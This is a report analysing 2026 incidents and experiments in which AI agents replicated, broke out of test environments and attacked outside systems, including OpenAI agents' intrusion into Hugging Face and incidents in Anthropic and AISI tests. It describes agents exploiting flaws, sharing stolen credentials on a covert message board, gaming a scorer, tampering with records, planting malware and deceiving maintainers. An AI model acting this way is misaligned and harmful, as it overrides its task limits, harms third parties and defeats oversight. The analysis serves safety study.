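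The targets were also much easier than most real servers. Each had a single simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and the web application stored login details for the machine it ran on, which Air and colleagues say is rare in practice. The prompt named the target, and every target had a suitable GPU. Few servers on the internet have one, and the researchers think that finding GPU servers an agent can reach and break into is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. To keep spreading, each copy has to produce at least one more on average before somebody removes it. With a 33% success rate it would need about three suitable targets, and with a 6% rate about 17.

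On the other hand, the researchers used general-purpose harnesses and didn't train any model for the task. An agent with money could also rent a server instead of hacking one. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single GPU that rents for $1–2 an hour, or $24–48 a day. A modest fraud or some freelance work could cover that, although this experiment didn't test whether an agent could earn the money.

This test measured capability, as do most tests in which the prompt states the goal. The evidence on propensity is mixed. AISI's December 2025 report found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when given access to a Kubernetes cluster and put under operational pressure. Similar pressure occurs in ordinary work, for example when a service is about to run out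 of capacity, and an agent may then copy itself simply to finish the job.

AI companies have reduced the role of replication in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, but the 2026 version dropped replication from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a release.

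### A worm that needs few GPUs

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, described an experiment in which most targets didn't need a GPU. They built a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed an open-weight model there. On other machines it installed only the agent program, which sent its requests to the models on the machines with GPUs.

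This combines the advantages of copying the weights and copying the program. Most of the copies are small, but no provider can revoke their access because the model they call runs on stolen hardware.

In 15 seven-day runs, the worm gained root, or the Windows equivalent, on an average of 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Guan and colleagues say that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 machines is 70% of the network's 33. The higher figure seems to be a share of the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm identified on average. The worm copied itself to nearly nine in ten of the machines it controlled, a far higher rate than most models achieved in the Palisade Research experiment by Air and colleagues. Two likely reasons are that it rarely had to move a large model and that the researchers had built a specialised harness to make up for the weaknesses of a small model.

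Guan and colleagues counted a machine as compromised only if the worm had full privileges on it, but they note that the worm didn't strictly need those privileges to replicate. Withholding root access on every machine would therefore make such a worm less powerful but might not stop it from spreading.

The researchers' precautions are also relevant to where a restriction should be placed. The agent several times rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so they didn't rely on protections inside the virtual machines, where the agent could alter them. They enforced the network rules from the underlying host and supplied software packages from a cache so that the worm never needed the real internet.

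The network was a very poor model of a real company's. Every machine had at least one planted vulnerability, nobody was defending the network, and the worm started on a machine inside it with help from GPU machines outside. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside review, calls the experiment stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. According to the review, dividing up the network, revoking credentials, isolating machines and installing patches would still interrupt the spread. Patching may need to be faster than before, though, because the worm exploited three vulnerabilities published after its model's training had ended, using public security notices that it read during the run.

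### From component scores to the whole chain

AISI says that if a model can't do all of RepliBench's component tasks, it probably can't replicate on its own, but even a model that can do them all might fail at the whole chain. The 2026 experiments help to test both claims.

Failure on a component test looks less reassuring than it did in 2025. No model could pass the identity check, which seemed to be a serious barrier. But the agents in the two hacking experiments never faced an identity check, because they took over machines instead of renting them. Failing a component rules out only the routes that require it. If an agent has a 10% chance of getting a machine by paying and an independent 30% chance of getting one by theft, its chance of getting one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%.

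Each step that an agent can't avoid lowers its chance of success, because the probabilities of completing the steps multiply. Suppose an agent has to complete four steps and has a 50% pass@10 score on each. If it gets ten attempts at every step, it completes all four about 6% of the time. If it gets only one attempt at each, its chance is about 1 in 50,000. The component scores are the same in both cases, so they are little help in estimating the agent's chance of completing the whole chain unless one also knows how many times it can fail and try again.

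Results from models of about the same age suggest how large the gap was between passing component tests and completing the whole chain. By the summer of 2025, two models were succeeding on more than 60% of AISI's selected component tests. In Air and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4, released that May, completed the chain in 6% of runs. GPT-5, released in August, never completed it in 47 runs, though its true rate could have been as high as 6%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but Air and colleagues' targets were easy and the agents still usually failed. The gap then closed quickly on those targets. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, completed the chain in 81% of runs.

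That 81% covers only the middle of the process. The agent didn't have to steal protected weights, because the researchers had put an open-weight model on its starting machine, and it didn't have to pay for anything. It also didn't have to keep the new copy running against opposition, which METR expected to be especially difficult. Air and colleagues ended their longest chain after three copies, and Guan and colleagues' simulated company never tried to stop the agent. Neither experiment shows how long a copy would last once the machine's owner or the company sending the bill started looking for it.

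## How OpenAI's agents gained administrator access in 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment started with a shared credential for downloading software and gained root and cluster-administrator rights on real systems, including some of Hugging Face's. Nobody had planted a way in, and the systems' owners were trying to secure them. OpenAI's technical report gives times in UTC for most of the steps, so readers can trace what access the agents had at each point and what kind of weakness gave them more.

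### From a package credential to an administrator token

Most of the agents' containers had no direct route to the internet. Many containers shared a credential for the package server, Artifactory, that let agents upload files as well as download software. On 12 May, an agent that needed a protein database file it couldn't reach left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

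The next day another agent needed the same file. It had filtered web access and looked for the file on Hugging Face using a stranger's access token that was already public. This agent was doing an ordinary task and used a credential it happened to find. Few tests measure how likely agents are to do this.

Agents made their first outside connection through Artifactory at 18:24 on 26 May. They exploited a flaw that made the server send requests for them. The agent with the spreadsheet had tried and failed to use the same kind of flaw on 8 May, but this time the agents had other agents' notes to work from. That evening more agents went online through WebCache, a service that gave some tasks filtered access to the web. They found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to set up a relay program on Hugging Face's own hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence linking that episode to the July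 intrusion. One of its internal teams noticed some forbidden internet access around late May, but agents were still misusing the Artifactory server in June.

Before 26 June, the agents had gained a connection that OpenAI had meant to deny them, but no new rights on any machine. That day, agents working on *ExploitGym*, the exploit benchmark, turned the shared credential into an administrator token. They used a zero-day in Artifactory, where an old component that renews credentials failed to check a forged token properly. They got the administrator token at 20:15, and by 20:37 they had created two administrator accounts of their own. They then installed plugins, and from 29 June they could run their own commands on the server.

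This was less access than "administrator" suggests, because the commands ran as the server's ordinary service user, which is only level 1 on one more machine. But the agents now controlled an application that much of the research environment depended on, and they used it to share commands, results and credentials.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network for open connections. Responders traced it to an *ExploitGym* run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. People roughly expect network scans in a hacking evaluation, so the staff may have thought the test was working as intended.

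The agents kept their access until their own traffic took Artifactory down late on 4 July. The next day, responders dealing with the outage found the agents' plugins and an account the agents had created. The responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new containers, blocked the flawed part of the software and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

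Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. The responders on 27 June had already identified the board, but the information seems not to have reached those leaders.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but a page helps only if the people who receive it stop the run, which they did not do on 27 June.

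### Online again after the rebuild

The repairs addressed the flaw that responders had found. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page after agents had found a different zero-day in Artifactory.

The agents no longer had the shared credential, but they could use parts of the rebuilt server without logging in. METR found that the minimum permissions needed to install packages also allowed agents to create folders, and agents began to use the folder names as messages. OpenAI had removed one unnecessary privilege but kept the shared service because agents needed the package server to install packages.

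Artifactory was also a weak barrier. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight separate vulnerabilities. The agents may not have used all eight in July, but when a product has that many unknown flaws, fixing one hardly changes *q*, the chance that a usable flaw exists.

### Root beneath the sandbox

On 9 July an agent working on an *ExploitGym* task gained root on the virtual machine hosting its container, and later that night a second agent independently did the same. This was level 3, but still inside a virtual machine. OpenAI does not name the weakness the agents exploited.

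Gaining root on its own machine did not get the second agent past OpenAI's outbound network controls. It still needed Artifactory, which other agents had been exploiting without root since the previous day. If OpenAI's account is right, the attack on Hugging Face could probably have gone ahead without any agent gaining root on its own machine.

The agents also had root access in a container outside the company. A customer of the cloud company Modal was running an application for CyberGym, a benchmark similar to *ExploitGym*, and the application required no login. Agents ran code in its container from 08:30 on 9 July and had confirmed by 11:34 that they had root access. The container gave them an ordinary computer with an open internet connection, which was more convenient than the awkward and limited method of relaying requests through Artifactory.

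Another attempt that began on 9 July did not require root access. Agents exploited another zero-day vulnerability to make Artifactory store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that later fetched the trusted image could have run the agents' code instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had done so.

### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets users upload datasets, and its production workers (programs running in containers on its own machines) open the files to prepare them for display. Anyone with an ordinary account can therefore give these workers files to process, which is how the agents got in.

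| Time (UTC) | Access at the start | Access gained | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | an internet connection | permission to write to the platform as an ordinary user | credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | an ordinary user's account | files from a production worker, including credentials | flaw in dataset processing |
| 11 July, 16:07 | the same | commands on one worker, later on 41 | second flaw in dataset processing |
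| 11 July | a process in a worker's container | root on the production machine beneath it | permissions within the worker's reach |
| around midnight | the same | a read-only, administrator-equivalent view of a cluster | stored credential that the worker could read |
| early 12 July | stolen production access | a new container with the host's disk attached, in another cluster | excessive permissions |
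| 12 July, 22:59 | a stolen network key | a connection to the company's internal network | stolen credential |

The agents needed software flaws only for the two steps into the workers. OpenAI describes no further exploit against Hugging Face after that, and the agents advanced with credentials and permissions they found along the way. Patching everything else on those machines would not have slowed the agents down.

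One agent wrote a small control program that let agents send commands to many compromised workers, which is presumably how the number grew to 41. The agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, source code, internal messaging and private network, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they modified a private repository and proposed a change to its code. The modification triggered an automated process that ran their code, but nobody merged or released the proposed change.

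GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model OpenAI was testing alongside its internal one, did not get as far. One of its agents reproduced the break-in on another worker, but Kubernetes denied its requests for wider access.

### Two accounts of the cluster access

The two companies describe the access to Hugging Face's clusters differently. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The disclosure reports "node-level access", meaning control of individual machines, and says the attacker moved into "several internal clusters". It does not claim that the attacker became an administrator of any of them. OpenAI's summary lists administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and, in another, a container with the host's disk attached.

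OpenAI's account also isn't fully self-consistent. In its detailed narrative, OpenAI describes the administrator-equivalent access as read-only, which its summary omits, and adds that agents created a container in a further cluster. It then describes the result as "administrative and host-level access across multiple Hugging Face clusters". A cautious reading that fits both companies' statements is that the agents had root on at least one production machine, a read-only view of one cluster, and the ability to start containers in two others. This access amounts to level 3 and a substantial part of level 4.

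Some other differences come from when each company wrote its account and what it chose to count. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the fuller timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. It starts at 02:28 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face treats the agents' preparations on other people's systems as the first stage of the campaign, and OpenAI lists them separately. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions with the help of logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had used. About 7,700 of them, or 44%, took place on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

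In its first disclosure, Hugging Face blamed the break-in on two flaws that each let the attacker run code. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face's later timeline describes one flaw that exposed files and another that allowed commands to be run, which agrees with OpenAI's account. The first disclosure describes the stolen credentials only as cloud and cluster credentials and "several credentials used by our services", while OpenAI's list includes database credentials, a cloud service key and dozens of keys for outside services. OpenAI's list is probably more complete, because Hugging Face was still assessing the damage on 16 July.

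### Root and cluster-administrator rights at OpenAI

On the morning of 13 July, agents exploited another zero-day in the rebuilt Artifactory, this time in how it handled a type of software package. The flaw let them run code on the server and steal its signing key, which they could use to make themselves administrators. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems the same day, but OpenAI had not yet noticed the stolen key.

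On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation run, which used a different internal model, found the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging credentials. Earlier agents had left these in a part of Artifactory that anyone in the environment could read. The new agents, which had not taken part in the original theft, used them to become administrators of the server, as earlier agents had, without repeating it.

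The agents then gained more access than any agent had before inside OpenAI. At 14:43 they took tokens from a compromised machine and used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 15:59 they gained root on the machine beneath an Artifactory container by adapting a public exploit for a recent kernel flaw that OpenAI hadn't patched. They also became administrators of the Kubernetes cluster, and at 16:35 they started a privileged container there. They had started with only a sandboxed process, and now had level 3, level 4 and the part of level 5 that let them create load balancers. Reading the monitoring tool's credentials was a step towards level 6, but it fell far short of controlling the company's security systems.

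The monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03, before the agents read the secrets or gained root on that machine. At 17:34, an agent finally solved a benchmark task by exploiting the intended software. Responders began stopping the *ExploitGym* runs at 17:37.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did not yet know that its agents had attacked the company. It was asking, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI had limited its response to the June network scan to the run that caused it, and it discovered the July attack partly through its request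 to Hugging Face.

That day responders shut down six agent-created containers, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. They began rebuilding the compromised cluster and moved research workloads into small virtual machines. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July. Its review of other activity continued into the autumn. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 outside organisations possibly affected by its models, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

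Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI models to help them analyse the attack, but commercial models' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The investigators instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Working with Redwood Research, METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

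Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started never joined the attack on Hugging Face. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the message board and no more than 3.5% took part in the attack. The rate was far higher among agents that had found the board. Of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Whether an agent attacked an outside company seems to have depended heavily on whether it had met other agents already doing so.

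OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret string for any task. But they had read the *ExploitGym* paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. They hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier runs that would reveal more about the scorer.

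METR used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing for several motives per agent. They found that 97 agents sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of other runs, and 66 sought credentials or infrastructure more generally. The models classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30, so both explanations have some support.

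The scorer that OpenAI actually used made no such check. The agents could have submitted the calculated strings and received full marks, so they didn't need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, the agents also tampered with their own records on a small scale, apparently to fool the automatic scorer.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back. One refused to take part after calling the activity malicious, and another decided not to use a key that could have deleted Hugging Face's running machines, though it kept using other stolen credentials. METR found that ethical hesitation very rarely limited the agents' actions.

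The agents cooperated much as in the case of shared discoveries in the arithmetic of attempts and barriers, since each could start where another had stopped. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials and later the first flaw in dataset processing. A second reproduced that flaw and posted its method, and a third was the first to run commands on a worker. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments to others, including early work on the scorer. Agents with little budget left sometimes ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, which a lone agent would have had no reason to do.

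The agents argued over who controlled shared files, accidentally impersonated one another and pursued wrong theories. They never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied. At about 01:30 on 12 July many of them stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and METR doesn't know why. The access they had gained by then is therefore a poor guide to how much they could have gained with more time.

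The agents also did not try to become independent in the sense used in the replication tests. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* notes that they earned nothing, bought no computing power and did not replicate themselves. They used many machines without permission, all of them paid for by others.

### What six days on site could establish

METR and Redwood's three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice after finding gaps in their data. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts and the messages from the main board. To check for missing material, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

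The figures for communication and participation are fairly solid. The accounts of what agents were thinking are less reliable, because nobody could read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of free credits on it. They found that it made several mistakes, including describing an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. They saw no sign that it was lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

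OpenAI limited METR's review to events up to 13 July, so METR didn't examine how agents gained root and cluster-administrator rights inside OpenAI on 19 July. METR also didn't check OpenAI's report. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI's lawyers had hired it. The strongest claims about access inside OpenAI therefore have less independent support than the claims about the message board. They are still fairly credible, since OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating how badly its own systems had failed.

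METR took no payment, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions. It also says it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some judgement calls during drafting, but it stands by its findings.

### Conditions that made the attack more likely

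The July runs were unusual in several ways, so the 3.5% isn't a forecast for ordinary agents. The main model was an internal prototype, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. Both models ran without the classifiers that block hacking requests, and some agents had budgets large enough to work for days. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

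Many agents also had tasks that may have been impossible to complete legitimately. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of *ExploitGym*'s 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These are 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to METR, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved using the assigned flaw. That is more than the 22% that no model has solved, perhaps because agents solved some of the others through a different flaw.

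Training seems to have made the problem worse, since OpenAI found that agents in one of the runs that contributed to the main model probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as training went on. In OpenAI's example, an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site and make the post show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser ran with root privileges, used them to give itself root access, changed the time, and received a reward. The task had nothing to do with hacking, and the only weakness was a misconfiguration.

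The scoring may also have encouraged cheating. An agent that admitted it couldn't solve a task received the same failing mark as one caught cheating, so trying to cheat carried no extra penalty. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who examined the scoring with two co-authors, thinks this was probably one reason for the behaviour, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*.

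OpenAI argues that its public products are much safer. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during *ExploitGym*. It says this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and harness used in production instead of the simpler research set-up. If that is right, a few paragraphs of instructions and a different harness can prevent more compromises than some technical barriers, without changing the agent's access rights.

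But OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and it wrote the test itself after it knew what had gone wrong. It doesn't give the rate before or after the change. A hundredfold cut from 3.5% would still leave about 7 attackers among 20,000 agents. The first agent to find a Hugging Face credential passed it to hundreds of others using only a message board. Presumably fewer agents would have joined the attack under the production instructions, but OpenAI hasn't reported how well those instructions work once an agent receives requests from other agents.

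## Other incidents in 2026 in which agents exceeded their access

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had ever reached the internet from tests meant to be sealed off. It found that they had, and had broken into other organisations' systems. On 28 July AISI noticed that agents in one of its tests were targeting real people. In both cases the agents used an internet connection that people had left open, by mistake in Anthropic's tests and on purpose in AISI's. Neither organisation describes an agent that first had to gain root on its own machine.

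### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three incidents in six of those runs. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, and staff found the incident in August while assembling records for METR.

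All four incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, the company whose tests of GPT-6 Astra use real software. The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In its instructions, Anthropic told the agents that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could look. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the agents could reach the internet.

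| Model | Route to the internet | Weakness used outside | Access gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | through other machines in the exercise | a password stored in a file | administrator of a third party's machine |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | directly from its container | flaws in a company's web application | credentials and a production database |
| Claude Mythos 5 | credentials found inside the exercise | a public software registry, then a scanner that leaked its credentials | a security company's live database |
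| Internal research model | through the machines it had to attack | an exposed debug page and a database flaw | one company's application |

The January case is the only one in which Anthropic says the agent gained administrator access to a stranger's machine. The agent got this access, roughly level 3, with a password and no exploit. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to get into, and read one person's personal information.

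The Opus 4.7 agents did more damage with less access. Their fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then found the real company's website. It downloaded every user's email address, pulled chat histories and deleted a user's account. The July account omits the deletion and mentions only that the agents extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of data. Withholding root access to a server does not stop outsiders from getting data that its application exposes to them.

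Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, expecting the fictional company to install it. It spent most of the run trying to get an email address the registry would accept, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of the scanners leaked credentials, and the agent used them to enter the company's database. An ordinary user process with a network connection could have done all of this.

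The test environment automatically shut down the internal research model's target after 24 hours. The model then looked for other targets, scanned about 9,000, and broke into one company's application, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been wrongly told they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic considered that judgment too generous. It still blames the misconfiguration, but it now says the models also interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task.

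Some of the evidence comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original agent's run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to have come from real systems, while the original agent clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions. That comparison overstates the difference, because the copies were asked directly and the original agent was not. Still, the original agent described what it saw as part of a simulation for 72% of its actions.

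Anthropic also edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's site in 69% of unedited reruns. Adding a domain record showing that the business was real and years old barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the agent only read public pages or user data. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 apparently knew the company was real and assumed it had permission.

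Mythos 5 was harder to stop. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope ended its attack in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, so an operator can't count on one sentence at the start of the instructions to stay effective for a whole run.

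The reruns also weakened the most reassuring finding in Anthropic's July account, that the newest of the three models stopped by itself once it recognised a real target. Anthropic had cited this among its reasons for "cautious optimism", but when researchers reran the model from the same moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic ran these experiments itself and relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. METR's 5 November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so it can't serve as a check.

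### AISI's test with an open connection

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two versions of a simulated network. The agents started in a Kali Linux virtual machine, according to the security company NeuralTrust. AISI deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

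In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent found an open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It invented people to vouch for the change and emailed the project's two maintainers under false names. A member of the public warned that the code was malware, and a maintainer rejected it. According to Scientific American, AISI wrote in its technical report that this was the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Schneier (2026) calls this kind of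 conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

The agent did all of this without root or administrator access, using email, a file-transfer service and accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub. AISI says that no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack the institute's own systems. The agent was stopped by the target's own restriction that only a maintainer could approve a change, and the maintainer was a person who looked at it. This is an example of Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege, with a person holding the second key. It worked this time, but AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

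AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* points out that this doesn't mean the agents stayed inside the test network. According to a diagram from AISI's report reproduced by Willison (2026), a member of the public who was suspicious ran the malicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. In the GPT-5.6 Sol run, the agent took over an account that an earlier agent had left behind and exposed a malicious server to the internet from its test machine.

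On 4 August, AISI published its findings and a second testing organisation reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had made further attempts in July to compromise outside systems. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), some of the attempts reported that day had succeeded.

### Misconfiguration or capability?

These cases can be read as human mistakes that correct restrictions would have prevented. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says, "The cause was not a model deciding to break out." Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that they had an open network and no filters.

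This account of what happened is hard to fault. All the outside effects depended on a connection the operator could have closed. Anthropic contrasts its cases with OpenAI's, where the agents escaped through a zero-day vulnerability. The Claude agents didn't have to get past a working barrier, and most of the techniques they used against their victims were basic.

The other reading is that capable agents reliably find such mistakes, so any estimate of how well containment works has to include how often operators make them. Anthropic's cases give some support to the claim that agents reliably find them. An agent used the open route in January, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it until late July. The agents also reached the internet in three different ways, although their instructions said they had no access. The news site BTW Media argues that the three July cases were different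 control failures, involving an ambiguous name, a public software registry and an unlimited search, and that no single blacklist would have covered them all.

But "reliably" is too strong. AISI's test is the best evidence, because the connection was open in every run and AISI reviewed all of them. Agents misused it in 8% of runs. An operator who runs Mythos 5 ten times under those conditions has about a 90% chance of at least one such run, since 1 − (34/43)¹⁰ is about 0.90. With GPT-5.6 Sol the chance is about 25%. These calculations assume the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, because some agents reused accounts and files that others had left on GitHub. A large testing programme therefore can't rely on every agent to leave an open connection alone, though a single agent often will.

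The agents were also more likely to look elsewhere when their task seemed impossible. Opus 4.7 had failed at its intended target, and the internal research model's target no longer existed. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It then tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software made the command for ending the task fail. The agent tried the command seven more times during the run. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope.

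Giving agents a working way to quit might therefore prevent some break-ins without changing access rights. Anthropic reran the internal research model with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, and in every rerun the model used it within four turns of losing its target. But impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, because AISI says some of its agents acted the same way when they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise as intended.

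Misconfiguration alone also doesn't explain why models behaved so differently when given the same kind of faulty task. Anthropic ran its models on a simulated exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. These rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

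Capability alone doesn't explain these incidents either. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the most capable of the models it compared, took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs, far fewer than Mythos 5. In simulated coding tasks that an agent could finish only by crossing its sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. An agent needs capability to find an open route, but whether it uses that route against outsiders also depends on its propensity to do so, which training can reduce even as capability rises.

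Anthropic produced two versions of Mythos 5, one of them trained partly on exercises meant to teach it appropriate boundaries, including when to accept that a task is blocked. It released the other version because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now says that leaving out those exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour in the worst case.

A rough formula combines the two readings. The expected number of runs in which an agent attacks outsiders is the number of runs, multiplied by the share of environments with an unintended opening, multiplied by the chance that an agent misuses an opening. Suppose a company does 10,000 runs and 1% of its environments have such an opening. It should expect about 21 attacks at Mythos 5's rate in AISI's test, or about three at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. If it keeps Mythos 5 but makes a tenth as many configuration mistakes,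 it should expect about two. Better configuration and a better-behaved model are both worth having, but neither reduces the number to zero.

The share of open environments is the hardest part to estimate. Anthropic's four incidents involved one partner and one misunderstanding about internet access, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to four independent ones. They show that a careful company can miss an opening for at least six months, but not how often companies leave one. AISI's case doesn't help with this estimate because the institute opened the connection deliberately. It later concluded that it had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved.

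The misconfiguration reading explains these incidents well, but it is a poor basis for a forecast unless there is some reason to expect operators to stop making mistakes. The capability reading rightly includes those mistakes in the estimate, but it also needs to account separately for how willing a particular model is to use them.

### What the number of incidents leaves out

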